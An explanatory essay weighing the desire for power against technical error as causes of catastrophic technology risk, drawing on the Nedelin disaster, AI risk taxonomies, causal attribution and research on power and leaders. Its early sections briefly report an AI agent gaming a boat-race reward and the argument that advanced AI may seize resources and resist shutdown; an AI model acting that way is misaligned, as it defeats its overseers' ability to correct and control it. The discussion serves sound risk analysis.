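# Desire for Power or Technical Error: Which Drives Catastrophic Technology Risk?

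## What does it mean to say that the desire for power causes more risk than technical error?

Nuclear weapons can harm people across a whole country or the whole world, engineered viruses probably could, and many researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to. Those who study such technologies disagree about the main source of the danger. Some blame people who want power, status or control and accept great risks to others to get it. Others blame errors in systems that nobody fully understands. A third group blames rivalry, which they think traps even well-meaning governments and companies. People's views on this affect whether they want checks on the ambitious or better engineering.

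Often both causes are present in the same event. On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, blew up on its launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Its first launch had been planned for July 1961 at the latest, but Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, moved it up to 7 November 1960, the 43rd anniversary of the revolution. Exhausted workers took short cuts and kept working on the missile after fuelling it, with some 250 people nearby. After a series of errors, including a wrong switch setting, the second stage fired while it was still on top of the first, killing Nedelin and nearly 100 others. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* attributes the deaths to his "desire for glory". But nobody meant the engine to fire, and it presumably would not have if the switches had been set correctly.

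Even the motive is less certain than that phrase implies. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Nedelin reportedly took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the missile would fly. His closest associates describe his decision to go to the pad, where he sat 15 to 20 metres from the rocket, as dedication, but other veterans say his attitude distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

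### The two causes, and how bad "catastrophic" is

The desire for power means wanting control over others, or the status that goes with it, either for its own sake or as a means to other ends. It covers Nedelin's anniversary launch, if he was after glory, and a company founder who wants to control a technology only because he distrusts everyone else with it. If the definition also included every wish to keep a job or win a contract, it would cover most of what people do at work and would no longer explain why some projects end in disaster and others do not.

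Technical error means unintended harm from faulty design, faulty operation or a system that behaves in ways its makers did not foresee. The switch at Baikonur was a case of faulty operation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review of arguments about AI risk, gives an example of unforeseen behaviour. Engineers designed a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed reasonable, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points without ever winning the race.

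The word "power" can also be used to describe technical errors, which causes a good deal of confusion. Bales and his co-authors set out an argument that advanced AI systems may acquire resources and resist shutdown because these steps help with almost any goal. If that happened against the makers' wishes, it would be misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. It would therefore be a technical error, even if it looked like a grab for power. Bales and his co-authors also note in passing that people might give an AI system power-seeking goals on purpose. In that case the desire for power would be human, and the system would be working properly.

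Harm that someone foresaw as possible, did not want, and risked anyway falls between the two causes, and ordinary language describes it poorly. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that an "accident" can involve plenty of blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts man-made risks by how many people it takes to set them off and by what those people know and intend, and gives this middle ground its own column.

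| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen, not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk: an unprecedented technology goes wrong | Accident risk: a system fault starts a nuclear war | Malicious risk: terrorists release an engineered virus |
| Many people | Latent risk: asbestos, before anyone knew it was harmful | Commons risk: countries fail to act together on global warming | Conflict risk: war or genocide |

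Much of the argument about motive concerns the middle column. A fault may explain why the harm occurred, but not why people went ahead when they knew a fault was possible.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Bales and his co-authors use a looser test: globally devastating harm, or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. The inclusion of autonomy matters because a bloodless but permanent dictatorship would cause few deaths but threaten autonomy directly. Grey and Segerie also list a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential outcomes. Counting lost freedom as well as lost lives will make the desire for power look more dangerous before anyone has examined any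 cases. The R-16 explosion falls far below either threshold, as do most industrial and military accidents, so lessons drawn from them about catastrophe are extrapolations.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI long divided its risks into misuse, in which people deliberately use a technology to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division considers only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. It proposes adding a structural perspective, which considers how technology shapes the situation in which people act and how that situation shapes the technology.

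Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped cause and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, a technology contributed to a disaster while working as designed and without anybody misusing it.

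Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw the distinction most sharply by asking what someone with each perspective would change. People who think in terms of misuse want to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while people who think in terms of accidents want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that changing one agent would make the harm much less likely. On the structural view, the risk would often stay about the same, because whoever took that agent's place would face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

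They apply this to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

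The category a case falls into depends on how far back one traces it, so counting cases by category cannot settle whether the desire for power does more harm than error. Later taxonomies have the same difficulty, and two of them disagree on whether to class the concentration of power as deliberate or unintended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. It discusses the use of AI censorship and surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly under malicious use. Grey and Segerie sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and they put power concentration under systemic risk, which they describe as threats that no single actor intended.

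The desire for power can lie behind a case in any of these columns. Misuse such as conquest or a coup is an attempt to gain control over others. Not all misuse has this motive, though. Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and aimed to bring about the end of the world. The desire for power can also cause accidents by leading people to rush or to accept a known risk, as in the usual account of Nedelin. The Uber engineers are a weaker example. They cared about how they looked beside rivals, which is a kind of status, but they also seem to have feared losing their unit, which is different from wanting control over others.

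Structure is the most disputed of the three. One can argue that the desire for power drives this risk too, because rivals must be competing for something, very often power, and one side's wish to lead puts pressure on the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples count against making this a general rule. They describe how AI might let a state track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. Its opponents would then have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if they wanted only to survive. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so both arm. One could reply that the desire for power is still at the root, because nobody fears a neighbour without thinking that the neighbour might want to dominate them. That is true, but the fear can be mistaken, so it can arise even when neither side wants to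 dominate the other.

Technical error does not always require a motive. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for failures that should be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another, even when the people in charge have good intentions.

### Three questions that writers run together

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate why a dangerous technology exists, what triggers a particular disaster, and what makes that disaster so large. The missile at Baikonur existed because Soviet leaders wanted an intercontinental weapon. A chain of errors triggered the disaster when an engine fired at the wrong moment. The disaster was so large because many people were close to the fuelled missile, and they were there because of the schedule. On a cleared pad, the same fault would have destroyed the missile and killed few people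 or none.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly divide human extinction into how a catastrophe starts, how it grows to global scale, and how it reaches everyone. In one of their examples, a nuclear power launches its weapons because a faulty warning system reports an attack, and smoke and dust then darken the sky and crops fail. The catastrophe starts by accident but grows through what they call leverage, a very large increase in damage in a single step, because a few people can set off an entire arsenal through a chain of command. They suspect that such leverage points are more common in technological and social systems that people designed to concentrate power or control. If so, the desire for power often determines how much harm an error can do, even when it didn't contribute to the error.

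The order can also be reversed, with a deliberate act early in the chain of causes and a blunder at the end. The deadliest accident in aviation history, which they also cite, was a collision between two airliners on a runway. A terrorist bombing at another airport had forced planes to divert to this one, and the resulting congestion ruled out the usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Classifying the collision by its trigger would count it as an error and leave out the bombing that helped cause it.

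*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires separate explanations for an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier and the loss of any chance to recover. Evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway. Applied to nuclear weapons, this means that a historian who proves that people built the bomb out of ambition has not shown that ambition will set it off. An engineer with a list of false alarms has not shown why thousands of warheads were waiting to respond to them. The two can both be right, and they often seem to disagree only because they use the word "cause" for different steps.

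### Why shares of blame do not add up

When ambition and error interact to cause a single event, it makes no sense to attribute, say, 70% of it to ambition and 30% to error. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't measure how much of the wall each man built.

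The usual way to identify a cause is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The epidemiologists Neil Pearce and Sander Greenland (2022) trace the idea to David Hume and use a table of illustrative lung cancer risks. Among 1,000 people over ten years, 35 get the disease if they both smoke and work with asbestos, 10 if they only smoke, 5 if they only work with asbestos, and 1 if they do neither. Without smoking, 30 of the 35 cases disappear, or 86%. Without asbestos, 25 disappear, or 71% (the paper prints 61%, an arithmetical slip). The two percentages add up to 157% because 21 of the 35 cases need both exposures, so removing either one prevents them and the sum counts them twice.

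Interacting causes don't have to operate at the same time. Pearce imagines someone who smoked at 18 to 20 and worked with asbestos from 45 to 65. A ruler may likewise put a weapon into service out of ambition, decades before a worn part sets it off.

This example illustrates the same reasoning with invented numbers, not real-world estimates. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from some technology depends on whether its developers desire power and whether it has a serious technical flaw.

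| Chance of catastrophe (invented) | Flaw present | Flaw absent |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for power present | 10% | 1% |
| Desire for power absent | 2% | 0% |

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% when both a desire for power and a technical error are present, 2% with only the error, 1% with only the desire for power, and zero with neither. Removing the desire for power then cuts the risk by 80%, and removing the error cuts it by 90%. The cuts add up to 170% because seven of the ten percentage points arise only when both factors are present, so removing either one eliminates them.

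To get shares that sum to the whole, one can use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which gives each cause its average contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be added. There are two orders here. If the motive comes first, it adds 1 percentage point (from 0% to 1%), and the flaw then adds 9 (from 1% to 10%). If the flaw comes first, it adds 2 points, and the motive then adds 8. The motive's average is (1 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points and the flaw's is (9 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.5 points, which sum to 10.

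This result depends on the convention of splitting the seven joint points equally, which nothing in the table requires. With only two causes, the but-for cuts and the Shapley values always rank them in the same order, and that order depends only on which cause carries more risk by itself. The flaw ranks first here because it carries a 2% risk by itself and the other cause carries 1%. If the joint risk were 50%, the flaw would still lead by exactly one Shapley point.

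The table treats motive and flaw as independent, but ambitious developers may hurry and so produce more flaws. This complication matters more than the choice of formula, and a formal model of a race can make it exact. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers who desire power build a flawed system 80% of the time and other developers 30% of the time. The risk is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2% with the motive and 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% without it. Removing the motive now cuts the risk by 93%, while removing every flaw but keeping the motive leaves a risk of 1%, a cut of 88%. This reverses the order of the two causes, although no number in the table has changed.

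Sometimes either of two causes is also enough to produce the same harm. Pearce discusses people who would fall ill from either of two exposures, so removing only one does not help them. Similarly, a company might release an untested system out of ambition, but also release it under pressure from competitors if it had no such ambition. When both causes are present, removing only one would not stop the release, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though removing both would stop it. The Shapley value would assign half of the effect to each. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that changing one agent often leaves the risk where it was, they may be describing cases of this kind, where a low but-for score for personal ambition does not show that ambition was harmless.

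Comparing many events instead of studying a single case raises the same problem in another form. Lewontin showed that when we divide the variation in a trait between genes and environment, the result depends on which genes and environments occur in the population under study. A trait can be wholly heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Similarly, if all the laboratories in a sample are equally ambitious and racing for the lead, a statistician will attribute the differences in their safety records entirely to engineering, even though ending the race might have prevented every accident.

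### What "more" can still mean

Some comparisons still make sense if the person making them specifies which one they mean. The simplest is whether one cause is present in more disasters than the other. Harmless cases matter as much as harmful ones here, because a cause present in every disaster tells us little if it is also present wherever nothing went wrong. The desire for power is present in most governments and large companies, including those that never caused large-scale harm, and every complex machine has flaws. Cases are also hard to classify. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any single category.

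For policy, it is more useful to compare which cause is cheaper to remove. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that it then kills everyone. Because these multiply, halving any one of them halves p, so it makes sense to look for the one that is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and very hard to lower, so money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid or securing food supplies, however much of the risk is attributed to g.

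The risk in the invented table is not a simple product of the two probabilities, but the same lesson applies. When motive and flaw are both certain, the risk is 10%. Making the motive half as likely lowers it to 6%, and making the flaw half as likely lowers it to 5.5%. Halving the motive is therefore more cost-effective if halving the flaw costs over about an eighth more. In real cases, the costs could differ by far more than that, in either direction. Testing a machine may be much easier than changing what rulers want, although a third option is to limit what rulers can do with the machine.

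The last comparison is about which cause would do harm by itself, and there are real cases on each side. Asbestos spread through buildings and workplaces before people understood the damage, and it would have done harm even if nobody had wanted power. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. For example, a tyrant is more dangerous with reliable weapons than with faulty ones.

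Whether the desire for power causes more catastrophic risk than technical error depends on what one assumes already exists. If there is already an AI system strong enough to overpower its makers, an error in its goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if everyone around it is modest and kind. If there is no such system yet, someone has to decide to build it, and their reasons become part of the comparison.

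## Why do some writers treat the desire for power as the deeper cause?

Many writers trace the decision to build dangerous technologies to the desire for power. They can accept that a switch or valve failed in a particular accident, but they call the desire for power "deeper" because they think it explains why the technology exists, who controls it and why its owners carried on after warnings. They do not all mean the same thing by the desire for power, and some of the best-known texts give fear as much weight as ambition.

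### Power as safety and power as appetite

The classic version of this argument comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He defined power as any means a person now has of getting some future good, including money, friends and reputation as well as strength. He begins Chapter 11 with happiness, arguing that getting one thing we want only clears the way to wanting the next. People therefore try to make sure they can satisfy their future wants as well as their present ones, and for that they need power. Hobbes concludes that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which stops only at death.

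People who quote this phrase often leave out the explanation that follows it, though SparkNotes' study guide *Human Nature* includes it. Hobbes says that a man may seek more power because he cannot be sure of keeping what he has without it, and not always because he hopes for greater pleasure or cannot be content with a moderate amount. In Chapter 13, Hobbes explains this insecurity by saying that people are nearly equal in strength and wit, and that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. He adds that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, so others who would happily have stayed within modest bounds must increase their own power to survive.

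Hobbes therefore only partly supports writers who blame ambition. A few people who love power, or even the suspicion that they exist, can make everyone else compete for it, though the others may only want to be left alone. The others' desire for power is real, but their situation produces it, which makes Hobbes an early theorist of the security dilemma. His remedy was a ruler strong enough to keep everyone else in awe. Later in the century, John Locke objected that this was like protecting oneself from polecats and foxes by agreeing to be eaten by lions.

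The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that some people want power well past the point of safety. In *Power* (1938) he defined power as the production of intended effects, and proposed it as the basic concept of social science, as energy is in physics. He thought people pursue power rather than wealth once they are moderately comfortable. He argued that the motive matters so much, even if few people feel it strongly, because those who do not much want power rarely gain enough influence to change anything. The people who do change things are therefore mostly those who want power a great deal. He expected this wherever no aristocracy or hereditary monarchy limits who can rule.

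In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Russell (1950) distinguished four desires that, unlike hunger, nobody can fully satisfy. Acquisitiveness is the wish to own as much as possible. He suspected that it comes from fear mixed with need, and described two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine and spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms, even though his household fed them well. He considered rivalry stronger, because many people will accept poverty if it ruins their rivals. Vanity, the wish for glory, grows with every success. Love of power outweighs the other three, in his view, and differs from vanity because people can have glory without power, as film stars do. His purest example was Friedrich von Holstein, who controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906 while living in a slum and avoiding the emperor. Holstein blackmailed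 his superiors but took neither money nor fame for it.

Russell gave two reasons to fear the desire for power. People show their power over others by making them do what they would rather not do, so those who love power are more likely to cause pain than pleasure. The desire also grows as people exercise power, so autocrats become more tyrannical the longer they rule. But he thought that the same desire drives most of the pursuit of knowledge and all advances in technique, and that a reformer may love power as much as a despot does. Whether it leads to useful or harmful acts depends, he said, on the social system and on a person's abilities.

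That concession is a problem for the whole approach, because if love of power lies behind both the vaccine and the nerve agent, it cannot explain why a laboratory made one and not the other. Part of the trouble is Russell's broad definition, which gives power to anyone who makes a machine do what they intended. The engineer who prevents an explosion has power in this sense, while an accident is a failure of power. The desire to control other people is much narrower, and it cannot be what moves most scientists. A defender could reply that a cause may be present everywhere and still be a cause. Every house contains oxygen, and no investigator blames it for a particular fire, yet firefighters put fires out by cutting it off. The reply works, but it shifts attention from the motive to whatever makes the motive dangerous in some places and harmless in others.

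Fear also matters more in Russell's lecture than his ranking of motives suggests. He said that fear of the atom bomb and the bacterial bomb was driving governments further towards the abyss, and that the first step was to reduce it. He left less room for sincere belief, since he thought that much apparent idealism is hatred or love of power in disguise. Sometimes it surely is, but if we treat every sign of conviction as a disguise, no evidence could count against the theory. Even Holstein, as Russell tells it, used his secrets only to get the foreign policy he preferred, which a man who believed in the policy would also do. A fairer test would be what someone does when the cause and their own control of it conflict, for example when a capable rival with the same aims could take over.

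### When power over nature becomes power over people

In *The Abolition of Man*, the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1944) applied the argument more directly to technology. He considered the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive, which people counted as victories of humanity over nature. Some people control each invention and can share it with others or withhold it. The others are also its targets, because aeroplanes drop bombs and the wireless carries propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over possible future generations, and a generation that used it for selective breeding would decide what its descendants were like without asking them. Lewis concluded that humanity's so-called conquest of nature is the rule of some people over others, "with Nature as its instrument".

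Lewis then considered the power one generation has over the next. Each generation shapes its successors but also resists some of what it inherits, which limits its predecessors' power. If one generation learned to shape its descendants' minds and bodies as it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, because they would live with choices made before their birth. Those choices would be made by a small minority of the powerful generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners. He thought they would have stepped outside the traditional morality that might have told them what to aim at, leaving only their impulses to guide them. He doubted that anyone in history had stepped outside that morality, gained power and used it benevolently.

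Lewis said he was not complaining about abuses that more virtue would cure. He granted that public ownership and public control of research could change who holds power, but thought it would then pass to majorities and governments, and that one nation would have power over others unless there was a world state. His argument is therefore stronger on who holds power than on what they want. A kind and modest group that could design everyone's descendants would still rule them. If this is right, there is reason to fear the concentration of power even where nobody craves it, and the Conditioners' motives affect only how badly things go.

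Lewis's three examples make his conclusion look more general than it is. Nobody can easily take literacy away from people who have it, and a vaccine's manufacturer cannot withdraw protection from someone already vaccinated. How much power an invention gives some people over others depends on how easily its owners can withhold it and how easily the people it is used on can refuse it. Lewis also assumes that the technology works. If the Conditioners misunderstood heredity or the mind, they would harm their descendants by mistake. That harm would be partly a technical error, made far worse because so few people had decided for so many.

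In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson ask who decides what new technology is for. They dispute the assumption, which they call the productivity bandwagon, that machines which raise output will eventually raise wages too. They argue that wages rise only if the machines make employers want more workers, for instance by creating new tasks, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. In medieval England, landowners and the Church took most of the gains from better farming and mills. In early industrial Britain, output rose for decades while most workers' pay hardly improved. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that technology could have taken other directions, and that the people who chose its direction had the standing to persuade everyone else it was right.

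One of their main cases is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869 and had no locks. Ten years later he persuaded a congress in Paris to back another canal without locks, through the hills and rainforest of Panama, although some engineers at the congress wanted locks. The French company went bankrupt, and some 20,000 people died, mostly of yellow fever and malaria. Doctors did not yet know that mosquitoes carried these diseases.

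It is hard to attribute de Lesseps's misjudgement to a desire for power. He may have enjoyed his fame, but he also believed in his plan, as did the small investors who put their savings into it. Acemoglu and Johnson write mostly about vision, meaning a picture of the future that powerful people sincerely hold and that usually suits them. People can hold such a vision without wanting to control anyone. De Lesseps's influence let his misjudgement override other people's better judgement, and a less celebrated man with the same idea would probably have lost the vote. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that power makes errors larger than that wanting power causes them. Acemoglu and Johnson apply the lesson to AI, where they think a small circle of company leaders has steered research towards replacing workers and collecting data. They are concerned mostly with inequality and lost freedom,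 and only lost freedom comes close to the usual definitions of catastrophe.

### Status, collapse and the few who make the risk

Luke Kemp, who studies extreme global risks at the University of Cambridge, makes the broadest historical claim. Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's curse* that for the first 200,000 years of human history, people lived in fluid, egalitarian societies that stopped anyone from ruling permanently. About 12,000 years ago, they began to rely on resources that others could loot, such as grain. Whoever controlled these resources could dominate the rest, and Kemp calls a society built on such domination a "Goliath". Carrington (2025) reports in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, a Guardian article based on an interview with Kemp, that the book covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies. In Carrington's summary of its lesson, people are basically egalitarian, but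 rich elites obsessed with status lead them to collapse. Kemp says in an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, that societies become unstable and start to collapse once they reach a high level of inequality and hierarchy.

He argues that past collapses often left ordinary people better off by freeing them from their rulers. He expects the next one to be worse because a single Goliath now spans the world and its members depend on one another. He also holds that a few groups create most of the risk to everyone: nuclear-armed states and their arms suppliers, big fossil-fuel companies, and the companies building advanced AI. If so, it is misleading to say that humanity is endangering itself, since most people have no say in these projects.

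Kemp's history shows why the desire for status cannot be the whole explanation. Human nature was presumably much the same before and after people began to store grain. If people lived as equals for most of their history and under kings for the rest, the change must have come from what they could seize and how hard it was to escape those who seized it. Kemp might well agree, since he gives lootable resources such a large part. But in that case the desire for power is roughly a necessary condition that is always present, and someone who wants to prevent the next disaster should look for resources that can be seized today as grain once was.

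There are also rival explanations of collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in 1988 that societies solve their problems by adding officials, armies and rules, that each addition brings a smaller return, and that eventually they lack the resources to withstand a shock. The shock could be drought, disease or invasion. These accounts can be combined with Kemp's, because an unequal society may cope badly with a drought, but inequality would then explain why the society was vulnerable, not when it collapsed. Inequality is also a poor measure of motive, because it can grow through inheritance or population pressure without anybody becoming more obsessed with status.

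The evidence makes these explanations hard to separate. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of Kemp's book, cites his warning that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Most of the inscriptions and the largest tombs come from rulers, so historians know far more about what elites claimed to want than about how everyone else lived or why they left.

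The small number of groups that produce the risk is not evidence of what motivates them. Uranium enrichment and the training of the largest AI systems cost so much that only a few organisations could afford them, whether they acted from greed, fear or public spirit. With fossil fuels, billions of customers also share in the decision by buying the product. The small number does mean that a rule binding a handful of governments and companies could cover much of the danger, and that one reckless group can do a great deal of harm.

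### Do people who want power tend to get it?

If Russell was right about who rises, people at the top should differ from everyone else. Psychologists have mostly studied the related question of whether people with certain unpleasant traits are more likely to become leaders. Three related traits make up the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration. Psychopathy is a mixture of boldness, callousness and impulsiveness without guilt. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, add sadism and call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of the four. They define narcissism and Machiavellianism, but not psychopathy, as including an obsession with power.

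Althaus and Baumann argue from history that malevolent people can and do rise to power. As far as one can judge after their deaths, Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had malevolent traits, and all three were directly involved in some of the greatest atrocities ever committed. With more powerful technology, such people could do lasting damage. In a project to build transformative AI, for instance, a leader who enjoys risk would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. The leader's personality would thus raise the chance of a technical error, in this case misalignment. The worst case Althaus and Baumann describe is a dictator who rules forever with aligned AI and a way to avoid death.

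Althaus and Baumann acknowledge several weaknesses in this argument. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and overlook it in those who did good. Power may also corrupt, in which case holding office would cause the traits. In places without the rule of law, people who shrink from murder and betrayal are at a disadvantage, so the same instability could produce both the malevolent leader and the atrocity. They even think it plausible that extremist ideologies have affected history much more than individual personalities have. They reply that leaders interpret ideologies. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's doctrine but caused much less harm.

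That comparison is suggestive, though the Soviet Union had changed by the time they took office. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), whom Althaus and Baumann cite, made a cleaner comparison by studying national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no such effect in democracies. So it does seem to matter who runs an autocracy, although a change in growth is not evidence of whether any leader was malevolent.

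More systematic evidence on who becomes a leader comes from ordinary workplaces. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a meta-analysis, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) pooled 92 independent samples from earlier research. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative one with leading effectively, and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership, a style that relies on inspiring people. The link with becoming a leader was weakly positive for men and close to absent for women. They concluded that worries about psychopathic bosses may be overblown.

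Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 weak, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, but even a link that small can matter at the very top. Suppose, for illustration, that psychopathic tendencies and success in climbing the ranks both follow bell curves and have a correlation of exactly 0.1. The most psychopathic 1% of the population would then make up about 2.3% of people in positions that one in a thousand attains, and about 3.3% in positions that one in a million attains. Extreme cases would be two or three times as common at the top as elsewhere, though about 97% of leaders would not be among them. No one knows whether a pattern found among managers holds for heads of state, and selection for psychopathic tendencies may be much stronger in a violent regime.

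The results also depend on how researchers define a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reviews earlier work that linked psychopathy to leadership when researchers counted the leadership positions people had held, but not when they asked peers who led informally. Perhaps people high in psychopathy are better at getting promoted than at winning followers. The results are similar for narcissism, which is closer to wanting power. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissism was positively related to becoming a leader but unrelated to leading well. Extraversion could explain the first result, since groups may choose outgoing people, some of whom are narcissists.

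Most of this research is also of modest quality. According to *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of work on the dark triad in organisations, most studies survey people once and rely on self-reports. Such surveys cannot show whether the trait came before the job, and a skilled manipulator has reason to lie in them. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are those whom no clinic or questionnaire has identified. They may be right, but then nobody has counted these people. On the whole, the evidence supports a mild form of Russell's claim, that people with these traits have a small advantage in reaching the top, but not the idea that they hold most of the positions there.

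### Does holding power make people take more risks?

Even a modest person might change once in charge. Russell thought that holding power makes people want more of it. Psychologists have tested a different effect, that feeling powerful makes people more willing to take risks, which would matter greatly for anyone who decides when a dangerous machine is ready. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reported five studies. In the first two, people who generally felt powerful, and people primed to feel powerful, judged risks more optimistically. In the third, cues to power that participants did not consciously notice shifted their preferences between safe and risky options. In the fourth, participants primed to feel powerful were more inclined to risk unprotected sex. In the fifth, people who felt more powerful in a face-to-face negotiation revealed more of their real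 interests, which the other side could have exploited.

Anderson and Galinsky also found that powerful people took more risks because they expected things to turn out well, not because they thought themselves more capable. If this held for ministers and chief executives, it would be worrying, because greater competence would not correct it. But the participants were students, and none of the five studies tested the claim, made in a press release on Newswise, that the findings apply to heads of state and CEOs.

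Later work has cast doubt on this line of research, partly because of how researchers make people feel powerful. In the most common method, described by Khademi, Schmid Mast and Zehnder (2021), participants write about a time when they had power over someone else. Participants can often guess the purpose of this exercise, and they may then behave as they think the researcher expects. The experiments summarised in *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* compared this writing task with giving people actual control over resources, and more participants guessed the hypothesis after the writing task. Power slightly increased risk-taking on a measure where nothing was at stake, but made no significant difference on two measures with real consequences.

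Research on "power poses", in which people adopt expansive postures to feel powerful, has also replicated poorly. Ranehill and her co-authors (2015) repeated a well-known experiment with 200 participants, far more than the original had, and kept the experimenter from knowing who was in which group. Their test had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. The poses made participants report feeling more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness to take risks. Another experiment, *Powerful postures do not lead to risky behaviors*, also found no effect on risk-taking. Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people primed to feel powerful played golf and darts much better. When other researchers repeated the work in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, they concluded that power may have little or no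 effect on motor skill.

Researchers who defend the writing task argue that its effects depend on how easily people can recall an experience of power, as Lammers and colleagues found, and that this may vary between groups of participants. This explanation is reasonable and testable, but it also means that the effect is more fragile than the early papers implied. Some newer work still finds an effect. Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022), in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, report that it was strongest when they induced both power and optimism, which fits Anderson and Galinsky's account of why powerful people take risks.

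The failed replications are evidence against the laboratory methods more than against the idea itself. A student who spends ten minutes remembering a summer job as a team leader is a poor stand-in for someone who has commanded an army for twenty years and hears bad news only from frightened subordinates. For the same reason, the positive results are not useful evidence about rulers either. Anderson and Galinsky also found that power had a weaker effect on people who felt responsible for the outcome. This would be encouraging for anyone designing checks on leaders, but it comes from the same studies and has the same limitation. Records of real decisions are better evidence, because the people in them held real power and their mistakes harmed others.

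## Have past disasters come from mistakes or from people protecting their interests?

Industrial accidents often leave good records of decisions, because investigators can collect memos and question those involved. The records are unusually full for two 1986 accidents, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. Scholars still disagree about whether the people in charge made honest mistakes or put their own interests ahead of other people's safety.

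Interests include money, careers, deadlines and reputations as well as power, so evidence that they lead to disasters only partly supports writers such as Russell, who blame the love of power itself.

### Accidents that need no culprit

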